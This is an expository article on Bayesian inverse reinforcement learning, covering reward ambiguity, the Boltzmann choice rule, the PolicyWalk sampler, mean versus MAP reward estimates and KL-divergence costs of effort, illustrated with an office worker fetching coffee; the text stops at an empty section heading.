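# Inferring rewards from behaviour with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and a cost of effort

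## The problem of reading goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a learner, usually a computer program, observes a demonstrator (a person, an animal or another machine) and infers the reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour.

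In the Bayesian version, the learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes behaviour. To do this, it needs a model of how demonstrators' goals lead to their actions. In the simplest model, demonstrators always take the best available action. This fits people badly because they also try to save effort. For example, they shop at the nearer store and settle on a chess move before they have found the best one. A learner that doesn't account for effort will mistake these shortcuts for preferences.

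The method already works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a 2024 project on Google Maps data. Its developers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers traded off traffic, distance, scenery and hills, among other things.

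### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

For example, suppose an office worker is at a desk, and the coffee machine is in a kitchen at the far end of a hall. The states are the desk, the hall, the kitchen and a final state in which the worker has had the coffee and nothing more happens. Every minute the worker either walks or waits. Walking moves the worker to the next state and waiting changes nothing, except in the kitchen, where both actions lead to the final state. The reward is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in every other state.

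A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always walk" and "wait at the desk forever" are both policies. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one minute away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total of future reward, discounted in this way, from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. If R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in the next state s′, then

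Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the states that action a may lead to).

The Q-values are easiest to calculate backwards from the kitchen, which is worth 10. Walking there from the hall has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and setting off from the desk has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting a minute at the desk before setting off has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Walking is worth 0.81 more than waiting, so the optimal policy is to go at once.

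### The inverse problem

So far, the reward has been known and the behaviour worked out from it. Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes his definition. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment. It must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In the example, the learner knows the floor plan, sees the worker get up and walk, and must infer the reward of 10 in the kitchen.

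Andrew Ng and Russell developed algorithms from the definition in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust recount that the two intended these algorithms for both science and engineering. Scientists could use inferred rewards to model how humans and animals learn, and engineers could give an inferred reward to an artificial agent that has to perform the same task.

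Control engineers had met the problem much earlier. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, a rule that converts the state of a machine into a steering signal, and looked for every performance index (the engineer's counterpart of a reward function) for which that law is optimal. He solved the problem for linear systems with one control signal and quadratic penalties. Within that class, some laws are optimal for some index and others for none, so behaviour carries information about the goal. That information comes partly from the restriction to quadratic penalties, though. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function if the choice is unrestricted.

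### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The same is true of MDPs. If every state in the office has a reward of zero, every Q-value is also zero, so walking and waiting are equally good and whatever the worker does is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore consistent with any behaviour, as is any other reward that is the same in all states.

Less trivial reward functions also fit the behaviour. Doubling the kitchen's reward to 20 doubles every Q-value, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A reward of −1 at the desk and 0 elsewhere describes a worker who has no interest in coffee but also leaves at once, to get away from the desk.

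Some alternatives are harder to spot. Suppose the reward function adds 4.5 for stepping from the desk into the hall and subtracts 5 for leaving the hall a minute later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later penalty comes to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the bonus. More generally, we can pick any number h(s) for each state and add to the reward for every action γ times the expected h of the next state, minus the h of the present one. Ng and colleagues named this potential-based reward shaping in 1999 and proved that it never changes the optimal policy. Rawat and Rust stress that it can matter a good deal once the surroundings change. If the door to the hall jams, so that walking leaves the worker at the desk, the worker has no reason to push at the door under the original reward but gets 4.5 for every push under the altered one.

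Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this ambiguity with a four-state example. A demonstrator moves among states s0, s1, s2 and s3 and keeps trying to return to s1. There it takes an action that leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3. Every other action has only one possible outcome. One explanation is that s1 carries a high reward. But a demonstrator who cares only about s2 may also return to s1, because the action there has a 30% chance of leading to s2, and the same reasoning applies to s3. Three reasonable reward functions therefore explain the same policy, and observing that policy for longer would not distinguish them.

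Russell already observed in 1998, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which every policy does equally well, and makes the calculation easy. But it is only a convention for breaking ties, because the worker's walk to the kitchen does not show that the worker prefers going there by the widest possible margin.

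### Learning the reward and learning the task

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the learner's purpose. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks. In reward learning, the aim is to estimate the reward function itself accurately, for instance to model an animal or predict an opponent at poker. Apprenticeship learning uses the reward function only as a means to perform the demonstrator's task well.

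An apprentice can perform nearly as well as its demonstrator without finding the right reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as their motivating example, writing that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. They described each policy by how much of each feature it accumulates over time, with later amounts discounted. If the apprentice's totals are within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, its performance is also within ε of the demonstrator's, for any true weights whose overall size is at most 1.

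Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces that distance iteratively. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin has shrunk to ε. Abbeel and Ng state that the final weights need not be the demonstrator's.

Matching the demonstrator's totals may be enough for a learner that will face the same roads. But the learner then also reproduces the demonstrator's shortcuts, including those that a tireless machine does not need. To keep the goal and drop the shortcuts, it has to identify which parts of the behaviour came from the goal.

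### Bayes' rule and noisy choice

The Bayesian answer to ambiguity is to keep all the candidate reward functions and weigh them. Let the learner consider just two hypotheses about the office worker. Under "wants coffee" the kitchen has a reward of 10, and under "indifferent" every reward is zero. Before seeing anything the learner gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the behaviour:

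P(reward | behaviour) = P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward) / P(behaviour).

The factor P(behaviour | reward) is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if that reward function were the true one. Suppose a worker who wants coffee sets off in a given minute with probability 0.9, an indifferent worker does so with probability 0.5, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. If the worker sets off, the posterior probability that the worker wants coffee is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. If the worker stays put, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%.

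The figures of 0.9 and 0.5 have to come from somewhere. With a perfect optimiser the first would be 1, and a single idle minute would then refute "wants coffee" for good. To avoid such verdicts, researchers commonly use the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′).

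The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. (Notation varies: Ramachandran and Amir write α for this parameter, and economists often use β for the discount factor.) With two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in Q-value. For the worker who wants coffee, walking has a Q-value 0.81 higher than waiting, so the probability of walking is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.81β)). For the indifferent worker the Q-values are equal, so the probability is one half at any finite β. The table gives these probabilities, and its last row also uses one half for the indifferent worker.

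| β | Chance of walking, if the worker wants coffee | Posterior for "wants coffee" after a walk | Posterior after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 58% | 38% |
| 5 | 98% | 66% | 3% |
| infinite | 100% | 67% | 0% |

One idle minute is weak evidence at β = 1 and close to conclusive at β = 5. The worker's assumed reliability, β, therefore affects the conclusion as much as the worker's behaviour does. Researchers usually fix β in advance, including when they train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for comparisons that cognitive biases are likely to distort.

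In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) traces the core of the argument for the exponential form to Duncan Luce's 1959 work. If the odds between two options depend only on the gap in value between them, whatever else is on offer, then the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Since the corresponding gaps add, the odds must be a function of the gap that turns sums into products. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, which leaves only the constant β open.

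The assumption fails for options that are near copies of each other, as Pitis acknowledges. If the worker gets a second, identical hall to the kitchen, the chance of setting off for coffee at β = 1 rises from 69% to 82%, although neither the worker nor the coffee has changed.

Researchers also interpret the randomness in more than one way. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as imperfect skill at choosing. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive a rule of the same form by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but for passing reasons that the observer cannot see.

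### The idle worker

Both readings treat deviations as random, but the effect of effort is systematic. If the worker sits at the desk for ten minutes, the posterior for "wants coffee" drops from 50% to under 1%, even at β = 1. This is because the Boltzmann rule treats each idle minute as a separate mistake by a worker who wants coffee, and ten mistakes in a row are improbable. But a worker who badly wants coffee and has a sprained ankle would also stay seated, and with each minute the learner would wrongly assign a higher probability to that worker not wanting coffee.

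Obermayer and Muckler met a similar problem when they applied Kalman's question to people. They took published mathematical models of human operators who use a hand control to cancel an error on a display, assumed that each operator was performing optimally, and calculated the performance index that the operator would be minimising. The index adds penalties on error to a penalty on use of the control, which in effect penalises effort. They had too few equations to solve for both kinds of penalty, so they set the effort penalty to 1 and solved for the error penalties. Had they set it to 2, the error penalties would have doubled and the index would have fitted the same movements equally well. Even with the effort penalty fixed, the error penalties showed little consistency across the data, and some were negative, which would mean that the operator preferred error. Obermayer and Muckler called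 the data inconclusive.

Their calculation could give at most the ratio between how much an operator minded error and how much they minded moving the control. In the office, the problem is easier to see but no easier to settle by watching. A person who did not fetch something may not have wanted it, or may have found fetching it too much trouble.

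## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, 2007 to 2011

The office learner weighed only two hypotheses. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir extended the same calculation to every possible reward function. In a problem with N states, a reward function is a list of N numbers, one for each state, so the prior covers an N-dimensional space. Each action the learner sees makes some regions of that space more probable and others less.

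### The model and its priors

The model rests on two assumptions about the demonstrator. The first is that the demonstrator tries to maximise its total reward, so it takes no random actions just to explore. The second is that its policy is stationary, so its behaviour in a state does not depend on the time or on what happened before. An office worker who fetches coffee in the morning but is too tired to do so by evening would violate stationarity.

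Stationarity allows the learner to treat the actions as independent pieces of evidence and multiply their probabilities. The Boltzmann choice rule gives the probability of each action aᵢ in its state sᵢ. We can write Zᵢ for the rule's denominator, the normalising term. Multiplying over all the observations and then by the prior for a reward function R gives the posterior:

P(R | behaviour) = exp(β × sum of all Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) × P(R) / Z′.

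Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards only to states, because they reason that observations usually carry little information about the value of individual actions, and they want to avoid overfitting. Their model therefore has no direct way to represent an action that is tiring in itself.

They propose several priors for different kinds of problem. The table gives each density up to a constant factor.

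| Prior | Density | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the same for every r between −Rmax and Rmax | problems where only the range of rewards is known |
| Gaussian | exp(−r² / 2σ²) | problems where most states have negligible rewards |
| Laplacian | exp(−(size of r) / 2σ) | the same, with more room for a few large rewards |
| Beta | 1 / √((r/Rmax) × (1 − r/Rmax)) | planning problems with a few goal states |
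| Ising | exp(−J × (sum of R(s)R(s′) over neighbouring states) − H × (sum of R(s))) | problems where similar states have related rewards |

Under the first four priors, each state's reward is independent of the others. The Beta prior suits planning problems less well than the paper suggests. Its density is high at both ends of the range, but it is also symmetric, so high and low rewards are equally likely. A planning problem with a few goals would need a version that favours low rewards.

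The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms influence each other. Ramachandran and Amir use it for adventure games in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure. A state records the player's position and facts such as whether the player has the key or the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one such fact, and their rewards are often similar. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The prior's parameter J sets how strongly neighbours' rewards are linked, and H shifts all rewards up or down.

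### The normalising term

Ramachandran and Amir treat Z′ as a constant. They note that it is hard to compute, but that their algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points, where a constant cancels. P(behaviour), the denominator in Bayes' rule, does cancel. But Z′ also includes the terms Zᵢ, which depend on the reward function.

In the office example with β = 1, the normalising term for a minute at the desk is exp(8.1) + exp(7.29), or about 4,760, if the worker wants coffee, and exp(0) + exp(0) = 2 if the worker is indifferent. If the learner leaves this term out, its probability that the worker wants coffee rises from 50% to 99.97% when the worker walks and to 99.93% when the worker waits. It should rise to 58% when the worker walks and fall to 38% when the worker waits. Without the term, the learner favours whichever reward function assigns more reward overall, almost regardless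 of what the worker does.

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) writes out the normalising term, as does *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which credits the full formula to the 2007 paper. The 2026 paper also points out that adding a constant to the Q-values leaves the likelihood unchanged, which is true only if the normalising term is included. With a handful of actions, the term is a short sum that takes almost no computation. The 2007 paper does not make clear whether its experiments included the term.

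A robot arm can move along infinitely many paths, so the term becomes an integral with no exact solution, and leaving it out is more tempting. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, worked out when this is safe. If rewards are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length 1, the term is the same for all reward functions only if the feature totals of all possible paths form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice. In one example, a person shows a robot how to hold a cup, and the robot has to decide whether the person wants it horizontal or vertical. As β grows, a robot that ignores the term always settles on vertical, even when the person wants horizontal. Hoegerman and Losey also simulated 100 people in each of three tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), and ignoring the term gave the least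 accurate rewards in all three.

### The PolicyWalk sampler

The posterior is too complicated for a direct calculation of its mean. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of the space about as often as its posterior probability warrants. The average of the visited reward functions then approximates the posterior mean. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

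1. Lay a grid with spacing δ over the space of reward functions and start at a random grid point R. Find the optimal policy π for R by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to any better actions.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R′ at random.
3. Calculate the Q-value of every action in every state under R′, on the assumption that the demonstrator follows π afterwards.
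4. If some action now beats the one that π prescribes, π is no longer optimal. Update it by policy iteration, starting from π.
5. Compare the posterior densities of R′ and R. If R′ is at least as probable, move there. If it is only 30% as probable, move there with probability 0.3 and otherwise stay at R.
6. Go back to step 2, keeping the updated policy only if the walk has moved.

PolicyWalk needs less computation than a simpler sampler that solves the whole planning problem from scratch at every grid point. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards and are easy to calculate. A small step on the grid often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and when the policy does change, a few rounds of policy iteration are usually enough to find the new one.

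Planning remains the bottleneck. *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (How and Michini, 2012) sped up the original method by concentrating on states close to the demonstrations. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Abate and colleagues note that the sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. They avoid this by sampling Q-values and deriving the rewards from them.

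### How fast the walk converges

A random walk is useful only if it covers the space in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk is fast when the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax, and Rmax is at most of order 1/N. In this case, the walk comes within an error ε of the posterior in N² × log(1/ε) steps, up to a constant factor.

The proof relies on a 1993 theorem by David Applegate and Ravi Kannan, which covers densities whose logarithm is not too steep and is nearly concave, roughly like a single hill. The sum of Q-values is convex in the rewards rather than concave, because each optimal Q-value is the maximum over many policies. The sum can therefore have several peaks with valleys between them. Small rewards keep the valleys shallow. With one observed action per state, their depth is at most 2βN × Rmax / (1 − γ), and the bound on the number of steps grows with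 the exponential of twice that depth.

If Rmax is 1/N, the N cancels and the depth no longer depends on the size of the problem. But at β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the depth is 20, so the bound still contains a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The walk may well be much faster than this upper limit, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Ramachandran and Amir argue that requiring tiny rewards is "not really a restriction", because the learner can multiply the computed mean by any positive constant without changing the optimal policy. This is true, but the tiny rewards have already affected the posterior from which the mean is computed. Only the product of β and the Q-values enters the likelihood, so at a fixed β, dividing all rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100.

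In the office, a kitchen reward of 0.1 instead of 10 reduces the advantage of walking from 0.81 to 0.0081. At β = 1, a worker who wants coffee then walks with a probability of 50.2%, and seeing the worker walk raises the probability of "wants coffee" from 50% to only 50.1%. Multiplying the reward by 100 afterwards does not recover the lost evidence. The learner could compensate by raising β a hundredfold, but this also restores the deep valleys. If β has to grow in proportion to N, the bound on the number of steps becomes exponential in N, so the theorem guarantees speed only where the demonstrations can provide little evidence about the reward.

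### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They used two imperfect demonstrators. One learned by trial and error, and they limited its learning so that it came close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised its reward over only the next k steps, with k slightly below the length of the task, much like a person who saves effort by not thinking all the way ahead.

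With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 for both demonstrators, and its policies lost less value when judged by those rewards. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, so PolicyWalk handled at least two kinds of error that it did not model. But Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal demonstrator and needs a complete policy, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

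Ramachandran and Amir also compared PolicyWalk's samples with the rewards that produced the same behaviour in a 16-state problem, and the two sets looked similar. For the adventure games, they filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior gave lower reward errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

### Why the mean reward is enough for acting

A learner that has to act on its posterior can look for the policy with the lowest expected loss, where the loss is the value that the policy gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the learner can find this policy by averaging the reward functions first and then solving a single planning problem, which is less work than averaging the loss over thousands of reward functions for every possible policy.

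The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy π. The values of the states satisfy V = R + γTV, and solving for V gives V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The value of starting in state s is therefore a weighted sum of rewards:

V(s) = sum over all states s′ of w(s′) × R(s′).

Each weight w(s′) is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted. The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Averaging over the posterior therefore affects only the rewards:

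average of V(s) = sum over all states s′ of w(s′) × (average of R(s′)).

The right-hand side is the value of π under the posterior mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value. It also has the lowest expected loss, because the value of the best policy for each reward function does not depend on which policy the learner chooses.

After seeing the office worker walk once, the learner at β = 1 assigns a probability of 58% to a kitchen reward of 10 and 42% to a reward of zero. To act on the worker's behalf, it should plan as if the kitchen's reward were 5.8, the posterior mean. The posterior mean is also the estimate of the reward function with the lowest expected squared error, so the same calculation works when the goal is only to estimate the rewards.

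The paper claims slightly more than this proof shows. It states the theorem for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses in different states into one number. The argument works for the sum of the losses, or for the loss from a given starting state, but it fails if the learner wants to keep the largest loss small. Suppose the reward functions A and B are equally likely and the learner can go left or right in each of two unconnected states:

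| | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, left | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, right | 0 | 0.9 |
| State 2, left | 1 | 0 |
| State 2, right | 0 | 1.1 |

The best policy for the mean reward is to go right in state 1 and left in state 2. Its largest loss is 1 under A and 0.9 under B, or 0.95 on average. Going left in both states has a largest loss of 1 under A and 0 under B, which averages only 0.5.

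*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version of the theorem that the proof does support, in which the distribution over starting states is fixed. This version holds for any transition probabilities, so the learner can plan with the same mean reward after the floor plan changes. However, it assumes that the learner will get no further information and aims only for the best average outcome.

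### The mean against the most probable reward

In 2011, Choi and Kim showed that the optimal policy for the mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. They recommended using the single most probable reward function instead, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

In their example, a demonstrator moves along a chain of five states, s1 to s5. One action, which we can call "advance", moves it right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other, "return", always takes it to s1. The reward is 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and zero in between, and γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to advance in every state. The learner is given the optimal action in all five states and the three middle rewards. It has to infer the rewards of s1 and s5, which lie between 0 and 1. Its priors are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true values.

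Even with this help, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses to return in s1. With a uniform prior, it chooses to return in both s1 and s2. The MAP estimate leads to the demonstrated policy with either prior.

The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a region with flat sides. In each state, the policy's action must be at least as good as every alternative, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. In the chain, if a demonstrator stays in place when it tries to move past the end, advancing from s1 is optimal only when the reward of s1 is below about 26% of the reward of s5.

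The prior means are far from this region. The priors are wide Gaussians that peak at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but cutting them off at 0 and 1 shifts their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The five observations do not move the posterior mean back far enough. Getting the MAP estimate right is easier because the priors already peak at the true rewards.

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger problems, grids of 576 and 1,024 cells, using the same priors and likelihoods for both. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was slightly closer to the true reward weights in all four problems for which they report both estimates, and its policies lost less value. With a uniform prior, its weights were further from the true ones in all four, though its policies still lost less value in three. The paper describes the MAP estimate as consistently better on both measures, but its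 results support this only for the Gaussian prior.

In a simulated car race, the demonstrator valued reaching the goal at 1 and speed at 0.1 per step. Both estimates overstated the value of speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. Although the two estimates differed by only 0.03, the mean's policy took 33 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP estimate's policy and 20 for the demonstrator. With the mean's weights, the car spent longer driving fast around the track before it finished.

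These results are compatible with the mean-reward theorem, which concerns the average loss over the reward functions that the learner considers possible, weighted by a correct posterior. The theorem does not guarantee the lowest loss in every case, or that the learner will copy the demonstrator. If demonstrators make Boltzmann errors, a demonstrated action may be a mistake, and a learner that minimises its expected loss should sometimes choose a different action.

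The likelihood allowed for errors, but the demonstrator in the chain made none. A learner that knew this could use an infinite β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) assumes that each observed action is optimal, so the posterior is the prior cut off at the flat sides of the region. The region is convex, so the average of any points inside it also lies inside, and the posterior mean cannot contradict the demonstrations. The conflict in the chain arises because the learner assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it was.

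The same mismatch may explain why the MAP estimate did better in the grids even with the correct prior, since the demonstrators there were optimal too. It may also be that the sampler, which needed far more iterations than the MAP search, did not find the mean accurately. Ramachandran and Amir had rejected the MAP estimate because the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest.

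### Doing better than the demonstrator

In all these comparisons, the learner fixed β in advance. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) infer the demonstrator's policy together with the reward function. They start with a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a prior over the policies that a demonstrator with that reward function might follow. They call the exponential likelihood of the 2007 paper an "ad hoc choice" and say it is probably the weakest point of that approach.

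In practice, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also use only Boltzmann policies, but they infer β from the data. Their basic sampler draws a reward function and a value of β from the priors, calculates the resulting policy, and accepts or rejects the pair depending on how well that policy explains the observed actions. A second sampler also infers the sequence of rewards that the demonstrator received.

A learner that knows the policy and the reward separately can avoid copying the demonstrator's errors. For example, an office worker who wants coffee may linger at the desk, but a learner that has inferred that the reward is in the kitchen can go there at once.

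Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging over 100 runs. The apprentice based on the simpler sampler consistently outperformed the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The apprentice based on the sampler that also inferred the reward sequence outperformed the demonstrator less reliably. None of the three older methods they tried, including PolicyWalk and Ng and Russell's algorithm, improved on the demonstrator on average.

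The demonstrators in these tests followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, so the learner's model of their errors was correct. People's errors may not follow this rule. On Ramachandran's advice, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis started PolicyWalk from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it improved on that solution only slightly. They attribute this to PolicyWalk's restrictive prior, but the formula they give for accepting a new reward function also lacks the reward-dependent normalising term, which could explain part of the poor result.

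In the follow-up paper *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) call the Boltzmann form itself "rather awkward and hard to justify". They propose a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the optimum, without specifying how its errors arise. The learner first infers the policy from the behaviour. For each possible shortfall ε, it then keeps the reward functions under which this policy loses less than ε in every state, and it weights the results by the prior probability of ε.

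This changes the conclusion about the idle office worker. Suppose the learner is certain that the worker would wait forever, both at the desk and in the hall. If the worker wants coffee, this policy loses up to 9 units of value, which is the value of walking on from the hall. If the worker is indifferent, it loses nothing. With an exponential prior on the shortfall ε with a mean of 10, the probability that ε exceeds 9 is 41%. If it does, both hypotheses remain possible and equally likely. Otherwise, only "indifferent" is possible. The probability of "wants coffee" is therefore half of 41%, or about 20%.

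Under the Boltzmann rule this probability keeps falling towards zero for as long as the worker sits. Here it stays at 20%, because the learner counts all the waiting as one flawed policy. But the prior on ε describes only the size of the shortfall, so it does not distinguish a worker who stays seated to spare a sprained ankle from one who has forgotten where the kitchen is.

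## Random choice as a sign of limited effort

People fall short of the optimum partly because choosing well takes effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that meets a predator. If the antelope compared every escape route, the predator would eat it before it finished. A sensible agent stops comparing early and accepts some bad choices. Under one definition of the cost of choosing, the best compromise between that cost and the quality of the choice is exactly the Boltzmann choice rule.

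### The price of departing from habit

The derivation starts from a default policy p₀, the probabilities with which the agent would act if it made no effort to choose. Effort moves the agent to a different policy p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of that move:

KL = sum over all options x of p(x) × log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as p gives more weight to options that are rare under the default. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If U(x) is the value of option x, the agent maximises

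(average of U under p) − (1/β) × KL.

Ortega and Braun show that the best policy is

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = sum over all options of p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)).

To see why, we can solve this formula for U(x), which gives U(x) = (1/β) × [log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the agent's objective turns it into (1/β) × log Z minus (1/β) times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. No other policy therefore does as well as p*, which gives the agent a net value of (1/β) × log Z.

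If the default gives every option the same probability, p₀ cancels and leaves the Boltzmann rule. The agent gives up 1/β units of reward for each nat of departure from its default.

Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the default is even, and β = 2. The table compares several policies.

| Chance of the better option | Average value | Divergence (nats) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
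| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The formula gives an accuracy of 88%, which is also the best of the five values in the table. Avoiding errors in the remaining 12% of choices would take more effort than the extra reward is worth.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm in the cost by assuming that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that rarer events have higher costs, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight options to four and then to two must therefore have the same total cost as going from eight to two at once. Only −(1/β) × log(probability) satisfies all three assumptions. They compare this cost to the work needed to compress a gas of one molecule to a fraction p of its volume at constant temperature,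 which is also proportional to −log p.

The derivation changes the meaning of β = 0 to an agent that has no resources for choosing and so follows its habits. Its choices look random only if those habits favour every option equally. The derivation also does not convert the cost, measured in nats, into seconds of thought. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun leave to future work how their cost relates to the time or memory a computation needs.

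### Effort over many steps

Control theorists were already using this divergence as a cost. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Emanuel Todorov starts from a system's passive dynamics, the probabilities of its next state if the controller does nothing. The controller can change these probabilities, but it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new and passive probabilities. In a 2009 paper, Todorov describes the divergence as a measure of how "large" an action is, and adds it to a separate cost for being in an undesirable state.

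This choice of cost also makes planning easier. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then z(x) equals exp(−state cost) times the average of z over the next states under the passive dynamics. These equations are linear in z and can be solved without searching over actions.

In some systems, the divergence is also a measure of physical effort. *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* uses the result that, in a linear system with random noise, twice the KL divergence equals the expected squared push, added up over time and scaled by the noise. Doubling the push therefore quadruples the divergence, as with the quadratic penalties that Kalman studied. Because of the scaling, a push adds less to the divergence in directions where the system already fluctuates a lot. *A translational cross-modal control-cost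 framework for executive breakdown* treats accumulated push and departure from habit as rival definitions of effort, to be compared on data. The two can differ when physical effort does not depend on the noise in this way, for example if a muscle tires quickly in a noisy direction.

A demonstrator for whom control takes effort at every step should also take future effort into account. Ramachandran and Amir's Q-values leave it out. As Rawat and Rust point out, the Q-values describe someone who chooses imperfectly now but plans as if every later choice will be perfect. The consistent version replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with the net value from the derivation, (1/β) × log Z.

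In the office example, with β = 1 and an even default, this raises the chance that a worker who wants coffee sets off in a given minute from 69% to 76%. Waiting is worse than before, because a worker who waits is likely to hesitate again or spend effort to avoid hesitating. An idle minute is therefore stronger evidence against wanting coffee. It lowers the probability that the worker wants coffee from 50% to 33%, compared with 38% under the original Q-values.

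### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

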